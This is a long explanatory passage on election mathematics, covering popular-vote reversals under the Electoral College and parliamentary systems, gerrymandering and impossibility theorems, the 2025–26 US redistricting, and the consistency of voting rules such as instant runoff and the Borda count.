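In 2020, Joe Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points but carried the tipping-point state, Wisconsin, by only 0.6. This gap of almost four points favored Republicans and was larger than the gap of about three points that made Trump president in 2016.

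The Republican advantage in the Electoral College had nearly disappeared by 2024. Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 points and the tipping-point state, Pennsylvania, by 1.7, with 312 electors to Kamala Harris's 226. Assuming a uniform swing across states, Harris would have needed to win the popular vote by only about 0.2 points to become president. Miller's inversion interval is measured in vote shares rather than margins, so it would be half that, about 0.1 points, which is close to the record low of 1988.

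The 2024 result is a poor guide to which party the Electoral College will favor in 2028, because the difference shrank by more than three points in four years. It also doesn't make a reversal unlikely in a very close election, because the roughly 40% estimate doesn't depend on a persistent advantage for one party. The 2028 election will allocate electors using the 2020 census, which will be eight years old by then.

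### The Interstate Compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would prevent reversals without abolishing the Electoral College. Each member state promises to give all its electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, whoever wins in that state. The promise takes effect only when the members have at least 270 electors between them. The winner of the national popular vote would then also win the Electoral College, as long as the member states and their electors keep the promise.

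The compact has 222 of the 270 electors it needs. Its members are 18 states and D.C., all led by Democrats, as Greene (2026) notes in *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here’s How*. Virginia joined in April 2026. In that November's midterms, Democrats won full control of five more states, which together have 61 electors, according to National Popular Vote (2026), the group that promotes the compact.

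Those five states are Pennsylvania (19 electors), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). The compact needs 48 more electors, so it can still take effect if one of the three smaller states doesn't join, but not without Pennsylvania or Michigan. The Associated Press' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) suggests that Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would need only two of the other three. That is enough if Michigan is one of the two, but Arizona and Nevada would bring the total to only 268, two short of the required 270.

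Support in these states is uncertain. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, favors a national popular vote, and Wisconsin's new governor, David Crowley, says he wants to discuss the idea with legislators. Nevada's incoming governor is open to signing a bill, according to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026). Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, once supported the compact but now declines to take a position, and Michigan's incoming governor hasn't announced one. All five are battleground states that would lose the special attention they now get from candidates. Nevada's legislature passed the compact in 2019, but the governor then, also a Democrat, vetoed it because he thought it would reduce the influence of small states.

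If enough states join the National Popular Vote compact, opponents will almost certainly sue. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, but it is unclear whether that requirement applies to this one. Another question is who would determine the national total. One constitutional law professor told NPR that a national vote would need uniform rules and a federal authority to count it. John Koza, the chairman of National Popular Vote, replied that the states already certify their counts, so someone only has to add them up. That would be enough in most elections, but in 1960 it would not have settled how many of Alabama's votes belonged to Kennedy, which could have determined who won the national vote and became president.

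## How often does the party with the most votes lose a parliamentary election?

Friedman (2024), in *Rule of the Fewer*, counted 53 reversals in 679 national elections, or 7.8%, across 28 established democracies between 1900 and 2022. In most of them, other parties bargained after the election and formed a government without the party that had the most votes. Only 13 followed directly from counting votes by district or state, all in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

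### From districts to a government

In a parliament with single-member districts, each district has a weight of one seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes. Miller therefore treats such "Westminster" parliaments as two-tier counts like the Electoral College, and finds that they produce reversals at least as often. Districts usually have similar populations, so unequal weights matter less than they do among American states, but third parties matter much more.

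If three parties are evenly matched, a candidate can win a district with just over a third of the vote. A party could then win just over half the districts with about one sixth of all votes, compared with a quarter when there are two parties. A third party can also help one of its larger rivals without winning any seats. If the third party is strongest in the districts that party A wins, A needs fewer votes for each seat, just as it would if turnout there were low.

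After a parliamentary election, the members decide who governs. If one party has a majority of seats, this is a formality. Otherwise the largest party may govern alone, or several smaller parties may form a government without it, so it is less clear which party has lost.

### What Friedman counted

Friedman defines the winners as the parties in the first regular government after the election. An election is a reversal if a single party outside the government got more votes than those parties combined. Opposition parties count separately unless they have a formal alliance, and a party that supports the government in parliament without joining the cabinet counts as a loser.

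| Country | Elections | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Denmark | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Finland | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Australia | 47 | 7 | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Canada | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| New Zealand | 37 | 5 | 14% |
| United States | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| Belgium, Germany, Iceland, Luxembourg and Sweden | 145 | 8 | 6% |
| Fifteen other countries | 262 | 0 | 0% |

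The sample leaves out countries whose rules make a reversal practically impossible, such as France, which elects its president directly, so the rate for all democracies would be lower than 7.8%. The sample's rate has fallen from 18% of elections before 1945 to 5% since. Twenty of the 53 reversals took place between the world wars, when parties were splitting and cabinets often collapsed.

Norway and Denmark top the list even though both have proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. Friedman explains this by dividing reversals into types. A *necessary* reversal follows from the seat totals, as when a party wins a majority of seats with fewer votes than its rival. A *contingent* reversal depends on negotiations that could have gone another way. Friedman classifies 13 of the 53 reversals as necessary and 38 as contingent.

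The last two, which Friedman calls *anomalous*, were the German elections of July and November 1932. President Hindenburg appointed cabinets that included only one party, which won 6% of the vote in July and 8% in November. The Nazis won 37% and then 33% but stayed out of the cabinets.

Contingent reversals are most likely under *negative parliamentarism*, where a government can take office without parliament's approval and survive as long as no majority votes against it. Under *positive parliamentarism*, a government must first win a vote in parliament, and a cabinet that excludes the most popular party often can't win one. According to Friedman, this difference explains why some proportional systems have had many contingent reversals and others none.

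Many contingent reversals have little to do with the referendum paradox. After Denmark's 2015 election, the Liberals governed alone with 19.5% of the vote, although the Social Democrats had won 26.3% and more seats. Both parties' shares of seats were close to their shares of the vote. The Liberals took office because other parties on the right preferred them, and the right-wing parties in parliament had together won more than half the vote.

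Whether New Zealand's 2017 election was a reversal depends on which parties are included on the government's side. Friedman counts it as one because Labour and its coalition partner, New Zealand First, together won 44.1% of the vote, just behind the National Party's 44.4%. But the government also relied on a support agreement with the Greens, who won another 6.3%. Including them gives the government's side a narrow majority of all votes.

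Friedman defends the narrower definition by arguing that parties run for office to govern, and that voters feel they have won when their party enters the cabinet. That definition is reasonable for studying how people react to elections. To compare two ways of counting votes, it makes more sense to check whether the same group of parties has a majority of votes but a minority of seats.

Even among the necessary cases, Australia's 2022 election is doubtful. Australians rank the candidates in their district, and officials transfer the votes of eliminated candidates to the voters' next choices. Labor had fewer first preferences than the Liberal-National coalition, 32.6% to 35.7%, but led by 52.1% to 47.9% when each ballot was counted for whichever of the two sides the voter ranked higher. A national count of those preferences would also have elected Labor.

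The postwar record is the most useful for single-member districts alone. Britain, Canada, Australia and pre-1996 New Zealand held 93 elections from 1945 to 2022, and Friedman's list includes 13 of them. Without Australia in 2022, the rate is 12 in 93, or 13%. The corresponding rate for the Electoral College is similar, at 2 in 19, or about 11%.

### Seven elections

| Election | Most votes | Seats | Formed the government | Seats | All seats |
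|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1951 | Labour, 48.8% | 295 | Conservatives, 48.0% | 321 | 625 |
| UK, February 1974 | Conservatives, 37.9% | 297 | Labour, 37.2% | 301 | 635 |
| New Zealand 1978 | Labour, 40.4% | 40 | National, 39.8% | 51 | 92 |
| New Zealand 1981 | Labour, 39.0% | 43 | National, 38.8% | 47 | 92 |
| Canada 1979 | Liberals, 40.1% | 114 | Progressive Conservatives, 35.9% | 136 | 282 |
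| Canada 2019 | Conservatives, 34.3% | 121 | Liberals, 33.1% | 157 | 338 |
| Canada 2021 | Conservatives, 33.7% | 119 | Liberals, 32.6% | 160 | 338 |

Labour lost the 1951 election despite leading by about 230,000 votes, mainly because of how the votes were distributed. It won very large majorities in coalfields and industrial towns, where the extra votes gained it no more seats, while the Conservatives won more of their seats narrowly. Labour's lead was also slightly inflated because four Ulster Unionists allied with the Conservatives ran unopposed, so nobody voted in their districts.

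In February 1974, third parties were decisive. Eight Ulster Unionists had sat with the Conservatives after the 1970 election, but the Unionists then broke with Prime Minister Edward Heath over his plans for Northern Ireland. With eight more seats, the Conservatives would have led Labour by 305 to 301.

Heath first tried to stay in office through a deal with the Liberals, who had 19% of the vote and only 14 seats. The talks failed because he wouldn't accept their demand for proportional representation, and Labour formed a minority government. Friedman classes the result as contingent, since a deal would have kept the party with the most votes in power. That government would have been fragile, though, because the two parties together had 311 seats, seven short of a majority.

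In New Zealand, too, the reversals came mostly from how votes were distributed. Districts had nearly equal populations, but Labour won safe city seats by large margins. The third party, Social Credit, probably also helped National, because it did best in rural areas that National held and so lowered the number of votes National needed there. In 1981, Social Credit received 21% of the vote and two seats. Labour's nationwide lead that year was only about 4,000 votes, so almost any small effect could have decided the result.

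Miller points out that Canada's 1979 election is the exception to the rule that reversals need a close vote. The Liberals won the popular vote by more than four points but finished 22 seats behind the Progressive Conservatives. They took 62% of the vote in Quebec and won 67 of its 75 seats, many by huge margins, but they won only three seats west of Ontario. Outside Quebec, the Progressive Conservatives led by about a million votes.

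No party won a majority in Canada's 1979 election, but Friedman still counts the reversal as necessary because Canadians expect the party with the most seats to govern alone. Only one government since 1900 has broken that convention, and it lasted eight months.

By 2019 the roles had switched. The Conservatives won 69% of the vote in Alberta and 64% in Saskatchewan, and took 47 of the two provinces' 48 seats. In the rest of the country, the Liberals were more than a million votes ahead. The same pattern held in 2021, although the Conservative share fell to 55% in Alberta and 59% in Saskatchewan. District size also helped the Liberals, but less: they did well in the Atlantic provinces, where each seat represents fewer people than in Alberta.

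### Elections in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 national elections in Canada and Australia, the party with the most votes also won the most seats. Canada's Liberals won 43.8% of the vote and 169 seats, while the Conservatives won 41.3% and 144.

Canadian provinces use the same system, and the party with the most votes lost in British Columbia in 1996, Quebec in 1998 and New Brunswick in 2018. In New Brunswick, the Liberals led the popular vote by almost six points but won one seat fewer than the Progressive Conservatives.

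The Conservatives clearly won both the most votes and the most seats in British Columbia's October 2026 election. They had 48.06% of the vote to the New Democrats' 37.37% in the preliminary count, according to Elections BC's *2026 Provincial General Election* (2026). The final seat totals were 64 for the Conservatives, 27 for the New Democrats and two for the Greens, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. Conservatives gain a seat in final election count* (2026). The Conservatives gained one of their seats, Burnaby South-Metrotown, during the final count, which turned a New Democratic lead of 66 votes into a Conservative lead of 64.

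Smaller parties can also win fewer seats than rivals with fewer votes. In Quebec's October 2026 election, the Parti Québécois won 59 of the 127 seats, five short of a majority (Guay, 2026, *Quebec election leaves Parti Québécois facing a divided legislature*). Another party won no seats despite receiving more votes than the left-wing Québec solidaire. Prime à l'urne's *Distorsions électorales et journalisme de données* (2026) considers this the most striking fact of the night. In Britain in 2024, Reform UK won five seats with 14.3% of the vote, while the Liberal Democrats won 72 with 12.2%.

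### Reversals under proportional representation

Proportional systems make it hard for one party to win more seats than a more popular rival, but a group of parties can win most of the votes and a minority of the seats. One common reason is that a party needs a minimum share of the vote to win any seats. In Israel, where this threshold is 3.25%, the four parties that backed Benjamin Netanyahu in 2022 won 64 of the 120 seats with 48.4% of the vote. The main parties opposed to him won 56 seats with 48.9%, because two of them fell just below the threshold. A small right-wing party also missed it with 1.2%, so it is debatable which side had more voters.

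An older case is Denmark's 1990 election, in which the two governing parties and the four that tolerated them won 91 of the 179 seats with about 49% of the vote. Several small left-wing parties had fallen below the 2% threshold. Kurrild-Klitgaard used Danish elections like this one to show that proportional representation allows reversals.

Miller (2015) shows in *Election Inversions under Proportional Representation* that reversals can happen even with a single national district, no threshold and a highly proportional formula, because parties can't win fractions of a seat.

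Suppose 100 people elect five members, so that each seat corresponds to 20 votes.

| Party | Bloc | Votes | Exact share of seats | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 27 | 1.35 | 1 |
| B | Left | 25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | Right | 33 | 1.65 | 2 |
| D | Right | 15 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each party gets the whole number of seats nearest to its exact share, which is about as fair as rounding can be. But this rounds both left-wing parties down and both right-wing parties up, so the left gets two seats with 52 votes while the right gets three with 48.

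Miller found reversals in recent Israeli and Dutch elections. Some remained after he recalculated the seats without a threshold, with the most proportional formulas and with only the parties that had won seats. He also found reversals in the allocation of US House seats to the states, where groups of states with most of the population can have fewer than half the seats.

These results prove that rounding to whole seats is enough to cause a reversal, but not that reversals happen often in practice. Ten parties can form two opposing blocs in 511 ways, but most of these would group parties that would never work together. The possible error is also small in a large parliament, so rounding can reverse only a close result. If five allied parties each lose half a seat to rounding in the 150-seat Dutch lower house, they end up 2.5 seats short, or 1.7% of the chamber.

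### Rules that guarantee a majority

Some countries correct reversals by giving extra seats to the side with the most votes. Malta adopted such a rule after its 1981 election, in which the Nationalists had 50.9% of first preferences and 31 seats, while Labour had 49.1% and 34. At the next election, in 1987, the Nationalists again had 50.9% and 31 seats, but the rule gave them four more and they governed with a majority of one. Friedman's sample omits Malta because the country didn't meet the sample's standard for a liberal democracy for long enough.

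*Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (Scriven and Kohli, 2026) studies a broader family of rules that give a chosen party more than half the seats. The usual argument for these *majority jackpot* rules is stability, since a purely proportional parliament may be unable to sustain a government. A *conditional* rule applies only in certain circumstances. In the paper's model of Armenia's system, a party that would get between 51 and 54 of the 101 seats gets 55 instead. An *unconditional* rule always produces a majority party. In San Marino, for example, if no list gets more than half the vote, the top two go to a runoff and the winner gets 35 of the 60 seats. Italian provinces use a similar method.

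Scriven and Kohli describe such guarantees with two numbers, p and r. If at least a share p of the voters have the same favourite candidates, and there are enough of these candidates to fill a share r of the seats, all of them must win. With p and r both equal to 1/2, a party with half the vote gets at least half the seats. That prevents a reversal in their sense of the term, but in a 60-seat parliament it could leave a majority party with exactly 30 seats, too few to pass a law. Guaranteeing a working majority therefore requires an r above 1/2 when the number of seats is even. San Marino's rule has an r of 35/60, and Armenia's has 55/101.

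These guarantees protect a party that wins a majority of the votes, which rarely happens when several parties compete. None of the seven parties that lost in the British, New Zealand and Canadian elections above reached 50%, so such a guarantee would not have changed any of those results.

A rule that always creates a majority must choose a winner in such cases, and the choice isn't obvious. In one of Scriven and Kohli's examples, which has the same preferences as Nurmi's case of strategic voting, 40% of voters rank A first, 35% rank B first and 25% rank C first. Under San Marino's rule, B would win a runoff against A with 60%. Yet 65% of voters prefer C to B, and 60% prefer C to A.

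## Can redrawing the groups change the result?

Redrawing the groups can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. In the running example, 6 of the 15 citizens favor A and 9 favor B. Suppose someone can sort them freely into five groups of three.

| Example of a grouping | Groups A wins | Share of all groupings with that result |
|---|---|---|
| AAB, ABB, ABB, ABB, ABB | 1 | 35.1% |
| AAB, AAB, ABB, ABB, BBB | 2 | 59.5% |
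| AAB, AAB, AAB, BBB, BBB | 3 | 5.4% |

A always wins at least one group, because with six supporters in five groups, at least two must share a group. It can't win four, because that would take eight votes. Someone who sorts the citizens deliberately can always make A lose by four groups to one or win by three to two. Random sorting would make A win only about once in 19 tries.

### Packing and cracking

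Redrawing districts to help one side is called *gerrymandering*, and the bottom row of the table shows its two main techniques. *Packing* puts many of the other side's supporters into a few districts that they win by needlessly large margins, like the two BBB groups. *Cracking* spreads the rest across districts that they lose, like the single B in each AAB group. The top row cracks A's supporters instead, making four of them the only A supporter in a group that B wins.

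American mapmakers do this with larger numbers. *Dumb and dummymander* (Schaller, 2026) describes packed districts in which the disadvantaged party has 75% to 95% of the voters, and cracked districts in which the party drawing the map has about 55%.

A party can win a large district with just over half the vote, so a party with 40% of the total vote could in principle win almost 80% of the districts. Gerrymandering can therefore nearly double a party's representation, as Mori (2026) notes in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*. The 25% limit on how little support can win follows from the same arithmetic.

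The technique is risky because it relies on narrow wins. In the bottom row, A would lose any of its groups if one A voter there switched sides, while B could lose a voter in each of its two groups and still hold both. A party that spreads its voters this thinly can lose many districts at once in a bad year. Americans call such a map a "dummymander".

### Why it is hard to define a fair map

One remedy would be to define a fair map and reject all others. *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2017) considers three requirements. Districts should have roughly equal numbers of voters and reasonably compact shapes, and neither party should waste far more votes than the other. A vote is wasted if it goes to a loser, or to a winner who already had enough votes to win.

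The *efficiency gap* is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes. In the top row of the table, A wastes four votes and B wastes one, a gap of 20%. The gap is 7% in the middle row and 33% in the bottom row, both at B's expense. Its inventors suggested treating a gap of 8% or more as a sign of gerrymandering, so only the middle row would pass.

Alexeev and Mixon prove that, however loosely one sets the three limits, some electorates have no map that meets them all. For example, if the two parties' supporters live thoroughly mixed together, with A slightly ahead in every neighborhood, then any district that is both large and compact resembles the whole state. A therefore wins every district, and B wastes every vote it gets.

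Alexeev and Mixon describe a square state made of 64 smaller squares, each with five A voters and four B voters. An algorithm that draws short dividing lines without using political data gives A all five districts, although B has 44% of the vote. They could cut the efficiency gap from over 38% to about 2% by drawing districts by hand, but only with contorted shapes. The least compact district scored 0.12 on a scale where a circle scores 1, and one proposal would flag any district below 0.20.

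Fair maps may still be possible in some places. If all of A's voters lived in the east and all of B's in the west, tidy districts with a small gap would be easy to draw. Real states fall in between. Massachusetts may be near the difficult end, since Democrats held all its House seats when Alexeev and Mixon wrote, even though its districts didn't have strange shapes.

Puppe and Tasnádi, in *Axiomatic districting* (2015), reach a stranger result. They look for a rule that takes the places where each party's supporters live and picks out the acceptable maps, subject to five conditions:

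- The rule treats the two parties alike.
- If two maps give each party the same number of districts, the rule accepts both or neither.
- When there are only two districts to draw, all the acceptable maps produce the same seat result.
- Two-district problems with the same possible seat results get the same answer.
- If a map is acceptable for a whole state, every part of it is acceptable for the area it covers. Puppe and Tasnádi call this *consistency*, and it would let a region that broke away keep its districts.

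No rule meets all five conditions, at least where mapmakers can get from any map to any other by redrawing two districts at a time. If we drop equal treatment of the parties, the other four conditions each sound reasonable, but the only rules that meet them all are gerrymanders, which always give one chosen party as many districts as possible.

The example of the fifteen citizens shows how this happens. Suppose a rule accepts the maps that bring each side's share of the groups closest to its share of the vote. A has 40% of the vote, so it should win two of the five groups, as it does in the middle row. But the two ABB groups in that row contain two A supporters and four B supporters, and B wins both. Sorting those six people into AAB and BBB would give A one of the two groups, which is closer to its one-third share of their votes. So the rule accepts the whole map but rejects that part of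 it, and redrawing that part to satisfy the rule would give A a third group and the election.

The grouping AAA, AAB, ABB, BBB, BBB also gives A two groups, and no part of it has this flaw. But a rule that counts only the groups won must treat it the same as the middle row. Puppe and Tasnádi conclude that an acceptable rule must either use more information than the number of groups won or give up consistency. Using more information seems the better option, although mapmakers can dispute each added criterion.

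### Changing the seat rule instead

A state could also keep its map and change how votes become seats. Aybas and colleagues score each allocation of seats on two kinds of error. The local error is the number of voters whose district has a representative from the other party, divided by the population of one district. The statewide error is the gap between a party's seats and its proportional share. The statewide error gets a weight w, between 0 and 1, and the local error gets 1 − w.

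When w is 0, the best rule is ordinary winner-take-all in each district. When w is 1, it is proportional representation, with each party taking the districts where it is strongest.

Aybas and colleagues call a rule *gerrymandering-proof* if moving voters between districts never changes the number of seats each party gets, as long as the statewide vote stays the same. They prove that, among these rules, only the one with w = 1 qualifies. This nearly follows from the definition, because if every distribution of the same statewide vote must produce the same seats, the seats can depend only on the statewide vote. If a rule gives any weight to local results, moving voters between districts will change a seat for some electorates.

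Partial protection is cheaper. In the bottom row of the table, A wins three groups, one more than its proportional share. Transferring one of them to B would leave two of its three members, instead of one, with a representative they voted against. This adds 1/3 to the local error and removes a statewide error of 1, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − w) × 1/3 < w, or w > 1/4.

Above that weight, no regrouping of these fifteen people gives A three seats. Gerrymandering could still work with other vote totals and numbers of districts.

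The drawback is that the result in one district now depends on votes elsewhere. Aybas and colleagues show that winner-take-all is the only rule in the family they study under which a party that gains support can never lose a district it had won. For rankings of four or more options, Mori proves that no rule meeting three basic fairness conditions gives the same result under every grouping.

### The American redistricting of 2025 and 2026

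US states normally redraw their House districts once a decade, after the census. In summer 2025, President Trump urged Texas to redraw its map early to gain Republican seats, and California's Democrats responded with a new map for their state. The wave of redrawing that followed was the largest since the 1960s, according to Michigan Public (2025). Mid-decade redrawing is most common when majorities in Congress are thin, as Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* (2026) points out.

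By June 2026, about two in five Americans lived in the ten states that had new maps. Lieb (2026), in *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, reported that Republicans thought they could win up to 16 more seats, with five in Texas, four in Florida, two in Ohio and one each in Missouri, North Carolina, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama. Democrats hoped for five in California and one in Utah, which made the expected net gain for Republicans about ten. Ohio's constitution required a new map and a judge imposed Utah's, so not all of the maps began as partisan projects.

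Before the redrawing, Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win the House, and afterwards by 4.9, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026). Harris lost the national vote by 1.5 points, so if every district moved equally, the national lead Democrats needed for a majority rose from about 1.6 points to 3.4. The new maps therefore roughly doubled the range of results in which Democrats could win the most votes but lose the House.

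The actual election was far outside that range. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats, their highest total since 2008, as Rakich (2026) reports in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*

Analysts disagree about how the new maps affected the results. Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes CNN's Aaron Blake, who counted only two Republican wins in 15 targeted districts, with another in Louisiana going to a runoff. Republicans lost four of the five seats they had targeted in Texas. Blake argues that the redrawing left the party with fewer seats overall, because North Carolina's new map spread Republican voters too thinly and Democrats took at least six Republican seats there.

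But in such a bad year, a party can miss most of its targets and still do better than it would have under the old maps. Rakich found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's map seemed to backfire, and only barely. These comparisons are better evidence than a count of missed targets. They also fit the prediction of the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai, who said before the election that Republicans would do worse without the new maps, according to Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026).

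Federal law does little to stop partisan maps. Supreme Court rulings from the 1960s require districts to have roughly equal populations. But in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court held that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, because the Constitution provides no workable standard for how much advantage is too much.

Claims about race follow different rules. Plaintiffs under the Voting Rights Act often show the court an alternative map with more districts in which a minority group is the majority. There are too many possible maps to check them all, but *Optimizing Districting Plans to Maximize Majority-Minority Districts via IPs and Local Search* (Brous and Shmoys, 2025) presents an algorithm that found significantly more such districts than a leading earlier method did for the same residents.

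In April 2026, *Louisiana v. Callais* made these claims harder to win. Among other things, plaintiffs must now separate racial explanations for a map from partisan ones, which is difficult where most Black voters support the same party. Within about two months, Louisiana, Tennessee and Alabama had moved to maps that eliminated or reshaped Democratic districts with large Black populations.

State courts and legislators can still block new maps. Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a voter-approved map that could have given Democrats up to four more seats, and Indiana's Republican-led Senate rejected a map that the state House had passed.

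### Borders that nobody drew for the vote

Most states and nations are older than the votes now counted by state or nation, so nobody could have drawn their borders to influence those votes. But borders can change, and when each unit has one vote, every split or merger affects the count.

Suppose a unit that voted for A splits in two. If A wins both parts, its lead in units grows by one. If B wins one part, A's lead shrinks by one. B can't win both, because it would then have won the original unit. If two units that voted for A merge, A's lead shrinks by one. If two units on opposite sides merge, the side with the larger majority wins the new unit. Ties aside, each split or merger changes the lead by one, while the pooled count of votes stays the same.

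In the five-country example, A wins by three countries to two. If Countries 4 and 5 each split in two, B wins by four to three. If we instead merge Country 1 with Country 4 and Country 2 with Country 5, B leads by four citizens to two in each merged country and wins by two countries to one. If we merge all the countries into one, or split them until every person is a unit, we get the pooled count.

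Changes to real borders have had the same effect. East and West Germany each had a vote in the UN General Assembly until 1990, when they united and kept only one. The Soviet Union had three votes, because Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats, and the countries that replaced it have fifteen. Switzerland partly guards against this problem by giving the two halves of Basel, which separated in 1833, half a vote each in the count of cantons. But when Jura left Bern in 1979, it became a full canton, and the total rose from 22 votes to 23.

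Splitting a US state in two adds two senators, and so two electors, even if the number of House seats stays the same. In 2000, Bush won by 271 electors to 267 and carried both Dakotas, Virginia and West Virginia. If the Dakotas had joined the Union as one state and West Virginia had never left Virginia, he would have had four fewer electors, and the election would have been tied. If Maine had also remained part of Massachusetts, Gore would have lost two electors and Bush would have won by 267 to 265.

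Those borders were partly deliberate. Republicans favored dividing Dakota partly because two states would elect four senators, and Congress paired Maine's admission with Missouri's to keep the numbers of free and slave states equal. Even a border drawn without political intent can still favor one side. The algorithm in Alexeev and Mixon's example took no account of party support, yet the party with 44% of the vote won no districts.

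Someone also has to decide which kind of group to use. The same fifteen people might belong to five countries, three religions and two language groups, and each grouping could produce a different winner. Anyone who groups opinions for an AI system by country, language or region faces the same choice.

Old borders are better than new ones in one way, because nobody can easily move them after a bad poll. The side they help can also change, as it did in the Electoral College between 1888 and 2016. But when old borders happen to favor one side, the advantage can last for generations, whereas a gerrymandered map normally comes up for revision after the next census.

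## Which voting rules survive splitting and merging the electorate?

Regrouping the voters can change the winner under majority rule. Theorists use two conditions, one much stricter than the other, to test whether other rules do better.

The weaker condition, *consistency*, requires that if two separate electorates both choose an option, the merged electorate chooses it too. (Puppe and Tasnádi used the same word for a condition on maps.) For the stricter condition, suppose someone divides the people into units, applies the voting rule in each, and then counts every member as having voted for their unit's result. *Representative consistency* requires that applying the rule to these new votes gives the same outcome as applying it to the original votes, however the people are divided.

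Simple majority between two options is consistent, as the comparison with Simpson's paradox showed, but it isn't representative consistent. In the five-country example, the first three countries choose A, so all nine of their citizens now count as votes for A, and A wins by 9 to 6 instead of losing by 6 to 9. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the units agree.

Any rule that respects unanimous votes and meets the stricter condition also meets the weaker one, because if every unit chooses X, all the second-stage votes are for X.

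### Rules that add up points

With three or more options, many rules fail even the weaker condition, but *scoring rules* pass it. These rules assign a fixed number of points to each place in a voter's ranking, and the option with the most points wins. If A has the most points in both the north and the south, it also has the most in total. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. The Borda count, which the Chevalier de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives 2, 1 and 0 points when there are three options.

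In the 1970s, John Smith and Peyton Young proved that a consistent rule for choosing winners from rankings must be a scoring rule if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and is continuous. Continuity roughly means that a large enough group of voters always outweighs a small one. McCune and Wilson (2025) conclude in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that any reasonable rule that isn't a scoring rule is inconsistent.

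The reason is geometric. Three options have six possible rankings, so we can describe an electorate by the number of voters with each ranking and treat those six numbers as a point in six-dimensional space. Consistency means that if A wins at two points, A also wins at their sum. The points where A wins therefore form a convex region, one without dents, and so do the points where B wins and the points where C wins. Three convex regions can fill the space only if the borders between them are flat. A flat border is a linear equation in the six numbers, which amounts to comparing two options' total scores.

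### Instant runoff in Alaska

Instant-runoff voting, which Australia uses in its districts, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. This repeats until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots. The method isn't a scoring rule, and merging two electorates can change which candidate is eliminated first.

Alaska used this rule in its 2022 special election for the US House, in which the Democrat Mary Peltola beat the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. McCune and Wilson divided the state's legislative districts into two groups so that Begich wins both. One group contains 12 districts and the overseas ballots, and the other contains the remaining 28 districts.

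| | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Eliminated | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 12,453 | 17,647 | 12,437 | Peltola | Begich 20,348, Palin 18,477 |
| Second group | 41,357 | 41,327 | 63,362 | Palin | Begich 65,929, Peltola 65,905 |
| Whole state | 53,810 | 58,974 | 75,799 | Begich | Peltola 91,277, Palin 86,044 |

In the first group, Peltola is eliminated by 16 votes, and most of her supporters who ranked a second choice chose Begich. In the second group, Palin is eliminated by 30 votes, and Begich then beats Peltola by 24. Statewide, Begich comes last and does not reach the final round.

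Margins this thin show that the grouping came from a computer search. But hundreds of other groupings of the districts also let Begich win both parts, and none lets Palin win both. This is probably because Begich was the Condorcet winner. The ballots show that he would have beaten either Peltola or Palin in a two-way race, but he had too few first choices to survive the first round.

The frequency of such failures depends heavily on what one counts. McCune and Wilson examined 416 real elections, mostly American and Scottish, after reducing each to its last three candidates. In 103 of them (25%), the ballots could be divided in two so that one candidate won both parts but lost overall. Most of those divisions could be artificial, however. When each part had to consist of whole precincts, they found failures in only 9 of 304 elections (3%). An earlier simulation that merged two randomly generated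 electorates produced a failure rate of about 0.02%.

The 3% figure is the most relevant to a candidate who might complain of having won both halves of a city but lost overall, and even that figure comes from searching all possible groupings of precincts. No such division exists if a candidate has a majority of all first choices.

### Condorcet winners and consistency

Replacing instant runoff with a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would have helped Begich, but it wouldn't give us consistency. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that the two goals conflict, and an example with nine voters is enough to show why.

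| Electorate | Rankings | Results in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First, 3 voters | ABC, ABC, BAC | A beats B by 2–1 and C by 3–0 |
| Second, 6 voters | Two each of ACB, CBA and BAC | A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, all by 4–2 |
| Merged, 9 voters | All of the above | B beats A by 5–4 and C by 5–4 |

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must choose A in the first electorate and B in the merged one. In the second electorate, the three options are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all options equally and all voters equally must declare a three-way tie. A is then among the winners in both separate electorates but loses in the merged one. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), this conflict can't arise with three options and fewer than nine voters.

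In the merged electorate, the Borda count gives A 11 points, B 10 and C 6. A still wins, as consistency requires, even though a majority prefers B to each of the other options.

One way to avoid the conflict is to choose a ranking instead of a winner. *Kemeny's rule* gives a ranking one point each time a voter orders a pair of options the same way, and chooses the ranking with the most points. Young and Levenglick showed that this is the only ranking rule that meets strong versions of both conditions, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*.

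In the nine-voter example, ABC is the best ranking for the first electorate, while ACB, CBA and BAC tie for best in the second. The two electorates have no best ranking in common, so consistency doesn't apply, and the merged electorate can choose BAC, which gets 17 points to 16 for ABC. But A still comes first in a best ranking for each electorate and second in the merged electorate's ranking, so the problem remains for people who care only about the winner.

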